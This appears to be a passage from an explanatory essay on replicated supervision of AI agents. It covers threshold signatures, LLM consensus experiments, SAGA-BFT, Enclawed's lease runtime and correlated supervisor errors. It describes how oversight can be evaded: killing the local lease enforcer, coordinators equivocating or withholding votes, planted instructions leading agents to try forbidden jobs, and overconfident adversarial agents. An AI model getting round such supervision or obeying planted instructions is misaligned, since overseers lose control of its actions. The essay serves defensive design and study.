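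Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret like this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of four supervisors should be able to use it. The line y = 7 + 3x passes through 7 at x = 0, and the supervisors each get one of its heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. Two points determine a line, so the first two supervisors can recover the secret as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. A supervisor with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line that fits that point. If three supervisors should have to cooperate, a parabola replaces the line.

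Some signature schemes let the supervisors sign without ever putting the key together. Let h be a number computed from the details of the payment. The first supervisor sends h¹⁰ and the second sends h¹³. Anyone can combine them:

(h¹⁰)² / h¹³ = h⁷.

This is the signature that the complete key would have produced. It is valid only for this payment, because a different account number would give a different h. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work back from h¹⁰ to 10. An intruder in the gateway can block the payment by withholding the signature, but can't create one without enough supervisors.

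*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, compares separate signatures with threshold signatures. Separate signatures take longer to verify as the number of approvals grows, while a threshold signature needs only one check. But a threshold signature requires a signing protocol among the supervisors and extra assumptions about how they set up the key. If one machine generates the key and hands out the shares, for instance, an intruder on that machine during setup could steal the whole key.

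Another drawback of the combined signature is that an auditor cannot tell from it who approved the payment. In the example, the result is h⁷ whichever two supervisors take part. Separate signatures show who approved, and they can also help an operator find out why an approval failed. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a verifier that counts separate signatures. The verifier returned different errors for too few signatures and for forged ones, and it caught an attempt to count one person's signature twice. It also rejected the signatures in all 1,000 trials that paired a genuine signature with a forged one. A working verifier should always do this, so the trials test the software more than the idea of counting separate signatures.

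*AuthGuard-R* points out that computing the signatures probably takes much less time than waiting for supervisors, especially human ones, to respond. It therefore lets supervisors approve some low-risk actions in advance, but ties each high-risk approval to one robot, one version of its mission, a limited set of actions and an expiry time. *HDP* (2026), a protocol that records what people have authorised agents to do, currently requires several approvers to sign one after another. Its designers plan to use threshold signatures so that approvers can sign at the same time.

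Joint approval may also make an agent less useful. When Zhu and colleagues tested signed approvals under a two-of-three rule, Claude used true claims in only 0.8% of cases.

### Should language models run the protocol?

The protocols described so far are fixed procedures that ordinary software can follow. Language models could instead try to reach agreement through conversation. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested how well this works.

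Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number and a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when at least two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The run succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

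Only 41.6% of 600 runs without Byzantine agents succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often (46.6%) than groups of sixteen (33.3%). Warning the larger model that Byzantine agents might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were.

A few lines of code would have succeeded every time. Each agent could send its number once, and all of them could then choose the smallest.

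Berdoz and colleagues also added one to four Byzantine agents to groups of eight honest ones and ran each setup 25 times. Even one Byzantine agent made agreement much less likely, although it had to send the same message to everyone and could not block or forge other agents' messages. Most failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely settled on an invalid number. In a payment system, this would mostly mean lost liveness, with correct payments stuck while the supervisors kept exchanging messages.

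The two models are small and date from 2025, and the tests covered only one Byzantine strategy. Current models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use any model for a task that simple code does perfectly. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly found that groups of language models can fail to agree even when the number of Byzantine agents is well below the maximum that the 3f + 1 rule allows.

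It is better for each model to examine the invoice and give a verdict, while ordinary code signs the verdict, sends it and counts the results. This also answers part of an objection in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which holds that the classical guarantees do not apply to language models because their outputs vary and their reasoning is opaque. Castro and Liskov do require every honest copy to produce the same result from the same input, and a language model may not. But if the model only supplies a verdict, the code around it can still be deterministic, and the honest supervisors will agree on which verdicts the group gave. A wrong verdict then counts towards f, regardless of its cause.

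The survey's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the bound assumes a fixed limit on the number of faulty supervisors, but a malicious prompt or a compromised software component can spread from one agent to the next. In a federation of four supervisors with one already faulty, the guarantee no longer holds once a second becomes faulty, and the protocol may not reveal this.

Supervisors should also return a short verdict, such as "approve" or "refuse" with a digest of the payment, rather than a free-form explanation. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) tried to get models to agree on the meaning of free-form explanations, using another model to judge how similar they were. Honest agents' explanations varied so much that this did not reliably separate them from hostile ones. When the agents gave short answers taken from the source text, the variation among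 honest agents fell about twentyfold, and a plain text comparison would have been enough. The paper also reports a flaw in its protocol. An adversary could force an exact tie and get the verdict it wanted from the fixed tie-breaking rule. A payment gateway can avoid this by treating a tie as a refusal.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses 2f + 1 agents and a majority vote. That number is right for tasks with one correct answer, because f + 1 correct agents can outvote f wrong ones even if the errors are deliberate. The paper's own reason is that model errors are like crashes because nobody intends them. This comparison is doubtful, since a mistaken agent gives a wrong answer while a crashed one gives no answer.

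### The claim that seven agents can tolerate six faulty ones

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of language models could tolerate six faulty agents out of seven, or 85.7%. This does not contradict the theorem that fewer than a third may be faulty, because the experiment measured something else.

The "Byzantine" agents were weaker models with ordinary instructions to answer the question. In one set of tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo played the faulty agents and GPT-4o mini the honest one. For each task, the researchers picked ten questions that strong models tended to get right and weak ones wrong. Each agent could adopt the answer of a more confident neighbour, and the group then chose the answer with the highest average confidence. The main measure was whether that answer was correct.

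In the most successful version, a small classifier estimated each model's confidence from its internal activity. When all seven agents could communicate directly, the number with the right answer rose from one to seven on both maths and safety questions. When the agents stated their own confidence instead, the share with the right answer rose from 70% to 90% on the maths questions but only from about 26% to 30% on the safety questions.

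These results show that a confident, capable model can correct weaker ones that are trying to help, but they do not show Byzantine agreement, in which all honest agents settle on the same answer even when faulty ones lie. With a faulty agent at the centre of a star-shaped network, the group's answer was right every time, yet on average only two of the seven agents ended up with it. If six of seven agents are faulty, agreement among honest agents is trivial because there is only one.

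The theorem is that when a third or more of the parties may be faulty, every protocol has some pattern of lies that defeats it. A protocol that survives one harmless pattern, such as honest mistakes by weaker models, does not contradict the theorem.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which agents state their own confidence. One of the seven agents gave poor answers and always claimed complete certainty. When all the agents could communicate directly, their average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% on 30 commonsense questions, and from 61.9% to zero on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Accuracy also fell with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol. Four agents running it answered every problem from another competition correctly on their own, but only 10% after exchanging answers with three adversarial agents.

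Lee and colleagues replaced the senders' claims with the receivers' judgement. Each agent scores the answers it receives and discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to a fixed number, if they score worse than its own answer. With this change, the four strong agents kept 93% accuracy against the same three adversaries.

Three liars out of seven is also more than a third, but this result does not contradict the theorem either. Each problem had one right answer, everyone saw the same problem, and the agents could check the answers for themselves. Under those conditions, 2f + 1 participants can be enough to tolerate f liars, which is seven participants for three liars. However, the experiment tried only one kind of lie, and a receiver that confidently misjudges correct answers will discard them.

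## Two replicated supervisors that were built and measured

Two projects have applied Byzantine agreement to the supervision of AI agents and published measurements. SAGA-BFT replicates the SAGA registry, which controls which agents may contact each other. Enclawed's runtime supervises agents that launch jobs on supercomputers. Both use Tendermint, a protocol in which one machine proposes a batch of entries, called a block, and the machines vote on it in two stages. Like Castro and Liskov's method, it needs 3f + 1 machines to stay safe and keep running when f of them send false messages.

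### SAGA-BFT's controller and database

SAGA's supervisor consists of a controller, which runs the protocols and applies each agent's contact policy, and a database, which stores the users, agents and keys. False information from either part can do harm, so Laws and colleagues propose replicating both. The system needs four controllers and four databases to tolerate one of each giving false information.

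The database is easier to replicate than the controller because engineers can use an existing Byzantine fault-tolerant database. The controller is custom software, so engineers would have to ensure that every copy processes the same requests in the same order and reaches the same decisions. Laws and colleagues describe this design but replicated only the database in their benchmarks because, they say, it accounts for most of the overhead. The version they measured would therefore not stop a controller from sending false information, and a complete version would probably be slower.

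### Where the throughput went

The benchmarks ran on one 16-core computer, with each copy in its own container. Ordinary SAGA used three copies of RethinkDB, a crash-tolerant database. SAGA-BFT used four copies of BigchainDB, which runs on Tendermint. On the most common requests, SAGA-BFT had about 1% of ordinary SAGA's throughput.

Laws and colleagues attribute this to the extra messages that machines exchange when some of them may send false information. Messages per operation grow in proportion to the number of copies in Raft, but often to the square of that number in Byzantine protocols. With quadratic growth, going from four copies to ten would multiply the messages by about six. But throughput fell only slightly when the researchers made that change, so something else was probably the main limit.

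BigchainDB itself is a likely cause. In *Hybrid Blockchain Database Systems*, Ge, Loghin and colleagues (2022) compared it with their own implementation of another database, Veritas, running each on four servers.

| Database | Faults it withstands | Peak transactions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Veritas on Kafka | Crashes | 27,335 |
| Veritas on Tendermint | Byzantine faults | 1,742 |
| BigchainDB on Tendermint | Byzantine faults | 175 |

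Veritas's throughput fell to about 6% of its original level when it switched from crash tolerance to Byzantine tolerance using the Tendermint protocol. BigchainDB also uses Tendermint but reached only a tenth of that reduced throughput. It spent 38% of its time validating transactions, partly because it checks for duplicates both in its queue and on disk. SAGA's workload is different, but a database with less overhead could plausibly make SAGA-BFT several times faster. Tendermint would still limit how far SAGA-BFT could scale, since Veritas on Tendermint fell to 292 transactions per second with 32 servers.

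A company with only a few agents may care more about the delay on each request. Laws and colleagues estimated that, for agents in Europe and Asia, the supervisor's part of setting up contact takes 2.45 seconds with SAGA-BFT, compared with 0.32 seconds with SAGA. The extra 2.1 seconds would lengthen the whole task by about 23% when two agents schedule a meeting, and by 6% when they write a blog post. This delay occurs once per access token, so if a token covers ten requests, the extra time averages about 0.2 seconds per request.

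The estimate assumes that all the database copies are on one local network, which keeps them fast but means one operator could control them all. Syros and colleagues write that SAGA could have several providers, but someone would first have to design the protocols between them. SAGA-BFT is therefore one supervisor spread over several machines, and becomes a federation only if separate organisations run the copies.

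### Every copy can leak

As in Castro and Liskov's method, one dishonest copy can leak the data it holds, which here includes users' email addresses, even if the honest copies outvote it on every decision.

Adding copies makes a leak more likely. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 3.9% with four copies to 9.6% with ten.

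A leak can also weaken access control. The database holds agents' addresses and one-time keys, and Laws and colleagues showed that an attacker who obtains them can try to reach an agent without asking the supervisor. They classify this as forbidden contact, which SAGA-BFT is supposed to prevent, but any one of its copies could leak the same records. The company would have to limit the damage in another way, such as storing less private data or replacing one-time keys more often.

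### SAGA-HYB and the cost of protecting a few agents

SAGA-HYB uses full replication only for the agents that need it most. It divides users and agents among groups of machines called shards, each with its own controller and database. High-privilege agents, such as the payment agent, go on shards that withstand Byzantine faults. Agents that need moderate security go on crash-tolerant shards with monitoring and auditing, and low-risk agents go on crash-tolerant shards without either.

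A router sends each request to the right shard. With n shards, of which b withstand Byzantine faults, the average delay is

r + [(n − b)T₁ + bT₂] / n,

where r is the delay from the router, T₁ the delay on a monitored shard and T₂ the delay on a Byzantine-tolerant one. For ten shards, one of them Byzantine-tolerant, Laws and colleagues calculated an average of 0.63 seconds, about twice SAGA's 0.32.

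Some agents wait much longer than that average. Requests to the Byzantine-tolerant shard still take about 2.5 seconds, while requests to the other shards take about 0.4. Making one of the ten shards Byzantine-tolerant doubles the average, and making five of them Byzantine-tolerant would raise it to about 1.5 seconds.

The router sends each request to the shard of the user or agent that the request is about, so the payment agent's shard decides who may contact the payment agent. When the payment agent tries to contact the supplier's billing agent, the billing agent's shard decides whether to allow it. If that shard is only monitored, it could give a false answer before anyone noticed. The router is also a new single point of failure, because all traffic passes through it.

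### How a supercomputer job keeps its permission to run

An agent on a supercomputer can commit thousands of hours of computing time with one command, and the job may run long after launch. Enclawed's runtime, described in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, October 2026), therefore supervises both the launch and the running job. Metere works for Enclawed, which sells the security device at the centre of the design. The core software is open source. An earlier version, described in *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), protected a single user's AI assistant.

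The launch goes through a gate made of fixed code, which compares the program, job size and time limit in the agent's command with the site's policy. The gate refuses any launch it cannot fully interpret. It does not use a language model, so an auditor can reproduce the decision later from the policy and the command.

Once the job is running, several supervisors called coordinators decide whether it may continue. A local program beside each of the job's parallel processes carries out their decisions:

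1. The local program sends the coordinators a regular message called a heartbeat, once a second in the tests. The security device signs it and reports whether it has detected tampering.
2. If the device reports no problem, a coordinator proposes a lease, which is permission to act for a few seconds.
3. The coordinators check the heartbeat's signature and sequence number, then vote. Each heartbeat can earn only one lease, so an old one is useless to an attacker.
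4. The local program counts the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin. The lease therefore ends for the process before it ends for any coordinator.
5. If the lease runs out, the local program pauses the process, and it resumes the process if a new lease arrives.
6. If the device reports tampering, or the coordinators evict the process, the local program kills it.

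Any change in policy or membership cancels all the leases, and every process must get a new one under the new rules. An operator can therefore withdraw permission without finding and stopping each process.

The length of the lease limits how long a process can continue after the coordinators lose their quorum. In the tests, processes with six-second leases paused 3.2 seconds after the loss, and those with ten-second leases paused after almost eight seconds. Shorter leases stop a job sooner, but they also allow shorter network faults to pause it.

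Like a SAGA access token, a lease allows many actions, so the coordinators agree once per lease instead of voting on each action. This suits a simulation that runs for hours, but a payment agent with a valid lease could make a fraudulent transfer in less than a second, so each payment would still need a separate check.

### Removing a coordinator on its own signatures

SAGA-BFT outvotes a dishonest copy, while Enclawed's coordinators can also remove one. Each coordinator signs its votes. If one signs two conflicting votes for the same block position and round, any other coordinator can submit both as proof, and the group permanently evicts the offender. A false accusation fails because the accuser can't produce both signatures without the accused coordinator's key.

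In standard Tendermint, this evidence doesn't expose every dishonest vote. A dishonest coordinator can vote for one block in one round and a conflicting block in a later round, ignoring the rule that should hold it to its first choice. An honest coordinator may sometimes change its vote between rounds too, so the two signatures don't prove that a coordinator was dishonest. If enough coordinators acted this way, they could get two conflicting blocks approved.

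Metere closes the gap by having coordinators sign a further statement, with no round in it, for each block position. An honest coordinator signs only one such statement per position, so signing two for different blocks always proves guilt. Any two quorums of three out of four coordinators share at least two members, so two conflicting blocks would provide enough evidence to evict at least two culprits.

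Metere checked this with a program that explores every possible state of a simplified model. With two dishonest coordinators out of four, the result held in all 90 million states. Without the extra statement, the program found a way to get conflicting blocks approved without leaving proof. The model covered only one block position and two rounds, so the check did not cover coordinators joining or leaving.

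Small design choices can determine whether such evidence exists. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied two versions of Castro and Liskov's protocol in cases where more than f copies are dishonest and two honest ones reach conflicting results. In the version that puts a digital signature on every message, one honest copy's records are enough to identify f + 1 culprits, provided that no more than 2f copies are dishonest. The other version sometimes uses authentication codes, which take less computation, and no culprits can be identified even with the records of every honest copy. Threshold signatures also hide who signed, which is one reason Metere avoided protocols that use them.

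Evidence of misbehavior can be useful even without Byzantine agreement. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) modifies crash-tolerant protocols, including Raft, so that an audit can prove which machine broke the rules after a safety violation. The audit comes too late to prevent the violation, but it may be enough for a company that can undo the damage. Neither approach can prove that a coordinator stopped answering deliberately, because a slow or broken one looks the same.

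### Two coordinators or four

Enclawed can run with two coordinators, but it needs at least four to keep running when one is Byzantine. With two, both must sign every block, so a dishonest one cannot grant a lease alone, but it can stop every job by refusing to sign. The last column of the table assumes that each coordinator is independently down 1% of the time.

| Coordinators | Signatures needed | Liars needed to get conflicting blocks approved | Coordinators that can be down | Share of time stopped |
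|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.06% |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.003% |

Two coordinators therefore stop more often than a single supervisor, which would be down 1% of the time. Every process pauses when the coordinators stop. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that a supervisor that fails closed has to be as available as the most critical system it governs.

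A group can start with two coordinators and add more as the number of processes grows. In one test, the group grew from two coordinators to four during a job, and the job continued after Metere shut down one of the original two. An earlier test had stopped because the group promoted a third coordinator before that coordinator's software was ready, and a group of three needs every coordinator's vote. A candidate now has to send a signed message showing that it is running and up to date.

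If a group of four evicts one coordinator, the remaining three must all sign every block, so any further fault stops the jobs. The operator should therefore replace an evicted coordinator quickly.

### Eleven attacks and a control run

Metere reports that twelve live attacks ended fail-closed, but one of the twelve was a control run with no attack. Each run used four coordinators and a simulation with 16 parallel processes. After each run, a separate program checked the coordinators' records from the beginning.

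| Fault or attack | Result |
|---|---|
| One coordinator crashed | The job continued |
| Two coordinators crashed | All 16 processes paused, then resumed 1.3 seconds after the coordinators restarted |
| One process lost its security device | The process was dead within 54 milliseconds, and the whole job stopped |
| One coordinator signed conflicting votes | The others evicted it, and the job continued |
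| Two coordinators signed conflicting final statements | The group evicted both, and the job continued |
| Two coordinators refused to cooperate | All the processes paused until an operator could intervene |
| Five attacks with forged, replayed or unauthorised messages, or an altered record | None succeeded |

In the fifth row, two of the four coordinators were dishonest, which is more than the protocol is meant to withstand. The group could recover because the dishonest pair otherwise followed the rules, and one of them signed the block that evicted it. In the next row, the dishonest pair withheld their votes and left no evidence, so the honest pair could not remove them.

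A separate set of tests used 16 agents running Gemma 4, a small model from Google. Some of the agents received planted instructions to launch forbidden jobs. Over five runs, the gate refused all 24 forbidden launches that agents attempted and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

The site's policy allowed only one program, running as a single process. The planted jobs clearly broke this rule, and every legitimate launch followed it. The tests therefore show that the gate still worked when an agent obeyed an attacker, but they give little evidence of how often it would refuse an unusual but legitimate command.

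The gate also did not stop the agents from making mistakes that the policy allowed. Their task was to simulate a fluid and report its pressure. In the best of three runs, only five of the 16 agents reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own logs. In another run, 12 agents used the simulation's default settings instead of the required ones. Because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, Metere recommends that sites recompute important results from the simulation's own output.

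Supervision did not measurably slow the simulation once it was running. It added about three seconds of start-up, which was 21% of a 12.6-second job but would be less than 0.1% of an hour-long one. All the coordinators and processes ran on one computer, so these figures exclude delays between machines. The computer had a single security device, which could sign only about 20 messages per second. When about 28 processes needed new leases at once, eight paused for about a second. In a cluster, each machine would have its own device.

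### Stopping the program that enforces the lease

Metere's conclusion that a compromised machine can stop jobs but never free one from supervision contradicts the paper's own list of limitations. The local program runs under the same user account as the job, so an intruder who controls that account, or the whole machine, can stop the program. The job then continues without a lease. The coordinators eventually evict it for failing to renew, but nothing on the machine pauses it.

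The local program therefore fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. A site could run it under a separate account, but that takes administrator privileges, which Metere designed the system not to need. For payments, it would be safer for the bank's interface to check the lease. Then an agent without a valid lease could not pay anyone, even if an intruder had disabled the local program.

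### Which actions are worth the cost

| | SAGA-BFT | SAGA-HYB | Enclawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The registry's records and, with a replicated controller, its decisions about contact | The same, for selected agents | Which jobs can start and whether they may continue |
| What stops it | Two of four copies failing | The same for one shard, or a router failure for all of them | Two of four coordinators failing, or either one of two |
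| What can still go wrong | Leaks | Leaks, and brief false answers on monitored shards | Wrong results from permitted jobs, and processes whose local program is disabled |
| Main cost | About 99% of throughput, and 2.1 seconds per contact | About twice SAGA's average delay, with one of ten shards fully replicated | About 3 seconds per job |
| Best use | A few contacts with serious consequences | Many agents, of which a few are high-risk | Long, expensive jobs |

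For comparison, *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) measured an unreplicated supervisor that added a median of 12.4 milliseconds per action over 10,000 simulated runs. Evaluating the policy took more than half of that time. The test did not involve intercontinental network delays, so the gap between 12.4 milliseconds and 2.1 seconds only roughly indicates how much delay replication adds. Two extra seconds would still hardly matter to an agent that pays ten invoices an hour.

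The size of the possible loss matters more for payments. Suppose a compromised supervisor would cost the company €1 million, and each machine has a 1% chance of being compromised each year. With one supervisor, the expected loss is €10,000 a year. With four supervisors that can tolerate one compromised machine, an intruder must compromise at least two. The chance of that is about 0.06% a year, so the expected loss falls to about €600.

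The company could then spend up to €9,400 a year on the extra machines and the engineers who maintain them. If a compromise would cost only €40,000, replication would save less than €400 a year, and monitoring a single supervisor would probably be better. But if one stolen administrator password opens all four machines, the expected loss is about as high as with a single machine.

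## When honest supervisors are wrong together

Suppose four organisations each run a supervisor for the payment agent, on their own machines with their own signing keys. The supplier file contains a forged confirmation of the new bank account. All four supervisors read it, treat it as genuine and approve the €40,000 transfer. The money goes to the wrong account, even though all four followed the protocol and their signatures are valid.

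A rule that tolerates one wrong verdict out of four doesn't help when all four are wrong. The supervisors may all be wrong because they share the same evidence, run the same model or different models trained on much the same text, or rely on the same prompt, search index or software tools. One misleading document can reach all the supervisors at once, whereas an intruder has to break into each organisation separately.

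### How many independent votes a group is worth

The usual measure of shared error is the correlation r between two supervisors' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if both supervisors are always wrong on the same cases. If each is wrong with probability p, the chance that both are wrong on the same case is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two supervisors are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that both are wrong at once is 0.01% when their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and about 0.5% when the correlation is r = 0.5, about fifty times as high.

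The same r shows how much a larger group is worth. Score each supervisor 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of one score. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A group of m independent supervisors would have the same variance if

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number of independent votes. Nine supervisors with r = 0.5 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 votes. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no group is worth more than two votes.

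| Supervisors | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1 |

### Programs that different people wrote

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority result. By the 1980s, Swedish State Railways was running two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. This check protects trains only if the programs rarely make the same mistake.

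*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, all 27 programs ran on the same million random inputs.

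The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent this, since every shared fault Knight and Leveson had found by then affected programs from both. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would have done little to reduce the shared failures.

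Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, and they concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Each of 23 models wrote a program in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. More than one program failed on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

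Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million. Anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 400.

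The two teams disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and thought none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. Ron and colleagues, who used the same specification, traced many of their agents' failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in it. An undefined phrase in a payment policy, such as "the supplier's usual account", could likewise lead supervisors from different companies to the same misreading.

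### Shared errors in language models

Different companies' language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

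Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that a model acting as judge tends to favour models similar to itself. A supervisor may therefore share blind spots with the agent it supervises as well as with the other supervisors.

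The 60% and 42% figures leave out cases where only one model is wrong, so they are not values of r. When supervisors can only approve or refuse, two wrong verdicts always match, so the relevant measure is how often both supervisors are wrong about the same payment.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often AI models make the same errors. Nine models from seven companies decided, for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people was treated as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

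All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The group got 72.0% right, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the group by 6.5 percentage points.

Two obvious remedies failed. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the group's worth to 1.93 votes. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies.

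Some of the sentence pairs were hard even for people to agree on, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on clearer questions. But on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and judging sentences is not the same as approving payments. (Zanolini has tested approval of payments directly, in an experiment that the next section describes.)

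In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined whether two checkers are safer when they come from different model families. They used 15 openly available models from five families and trained simple classifiers to detect, from each model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

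The formula for two supervisors helps explain this. If each accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 0.2² + 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.8% of them at r = 0.36, and 8.2% at r = 0.26. Halving each supervisor's error rate to 10% would lower the figure much more, to 4.2% even at r = 0.36. A company choosing a second supervisor should therefore not accept a much less accurate model just because it comes from a different family.

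### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The effective number of votes can't show how often a quorum will be wrong, because it depends only on how supervisors fail in pairs. The table gives two possible histories for three supervisors that judged the same 100 bad payments. In both, each supervisor wrongly approved ten payments, and each pair wrongly approved four of the same payments. The correlation is therefore 0.33 in both, and the effective number of votes is 1.8.

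| Out of 100 bad payments | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| All three supervisors approved | 4 | 0 |
| Exactly two approved | 0 | 12 |
| Exactly one approved | 18 | 6 |
| None approved | 78 | 82 |
| Paid if the rule requires two approvals | 4 | 12 |
| Paid if the rule requires three approvals | 4 | 0 |

Requiring a third approval would have prevented every loss in history B and none in history A. Nobody could have predicted this from the error rates and correlations, which are the same in both histories.

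*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general for three or more models and shows that it matters in practice. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on 2.1%. Some of the 17 may be due to faults in the answer key or the automatic grading, since either would affect every model at once.

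The prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as Chen added more. He explains this with a simple model. With probability π, a problem defeats everyone. Otherwise, each model is wrong independently with probability α. The chance that all m models are wrong is then

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

As m grows, the second term vanishes, leaving only the first. If one forged confirmation in 200 is good enough to fool any supervisor that reads it, adding supervisors cannot bring the risk per forgery below 0.5%.

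### The Honest Quorum Problem

He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, build such errors into the theory of quorums. The problem is that supervisors can follow the voting protocol perfectly, yet enough of them may still approve a bad action for it to pass. "Honest" here means only that a supervisor follows the protocol. It signs its own verdict, answers on time and does not equivocate, but its verdict may still be wrong, for example because it was fooled.

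He and Yu prove that a rule that only counts signatures cannot guarantee that a bad action is rejected when honest supervisors are wrong together. The same signatures could appear on a good action and on a bad one, and the rule would have to accept both. A guarantee also requires something such as an independent check of the action or a limit on how many supervisors can be fooled together.

They take the second approach and set three budgets for a group of N supervisors:

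- f is the largest number of Byzantine supervisors.
- e is the largest number of honest supervisors that wrongly endorse the same bad action.
- u is the largest number of honest supervisors whose support is unusable when the action is good, because they refuse it, abstain, answer too late or return a verdict that the system cannot match with the others.

The budget f is an ordinary assumption about intruders. The other two are statistical, and each may fail with a small probability that the designer chooses.

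If an action needs q approvals, the budgets lead to three conditions. A bad action can collect at most f signatures from Byzantine supervisors and e from fooled ones, so it cannot go through if

q > f + e.

As with ordinary quorums, two conflicting actions cannot both go through if

2q − N > f.

Finally, a good action must still pass when the Byzantine supervisors stay silent and u honest ones give no usable support. That requires

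q ≤ N − f − u.

If e and u are both zero, the conditions reduce to the familiar result that a group of 3f + 1 needs 2f + 1 approvals.

### Seven supervisors and five approvals

With seven supervisors and f = 1, e = 2 and u = 1, only a threshold of five works. If e rises to 4, no threshold works. The threshold is also five in a worked example by He and Yu.

| Requirement | Approvals needed if e = 2 | Approvals needed if e = 4 |
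|---|---|---|
| No bad action goes through | At least 4 | At least 6 |
| No two conflicting actions go through | At least 5 | At least 5 |
| Good actions go through | At most 5 | At most 5 |

At e = 4, the company has to risk either approving fraudulent payments or blocking genuine ones. A threshold of five would let one Byzantine supervisor and four fooled ones approve a fraudulent payment. A threshold of six would stop that payment, but it could block genuine payments whenever one supervisor stayed silent and another mistakenly refused.

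An eighth supervisor solves the problem only if it does not make the same mistakes as the four. With N = 8 and e still at 4, a threshold of six meets every condition. If the new supervisor is another copy of the model that the four use, e rises to 5. The company then needs at least seven approvals but can count on only six. Each added copy raises both numbers by one, so the company is always one approval short.

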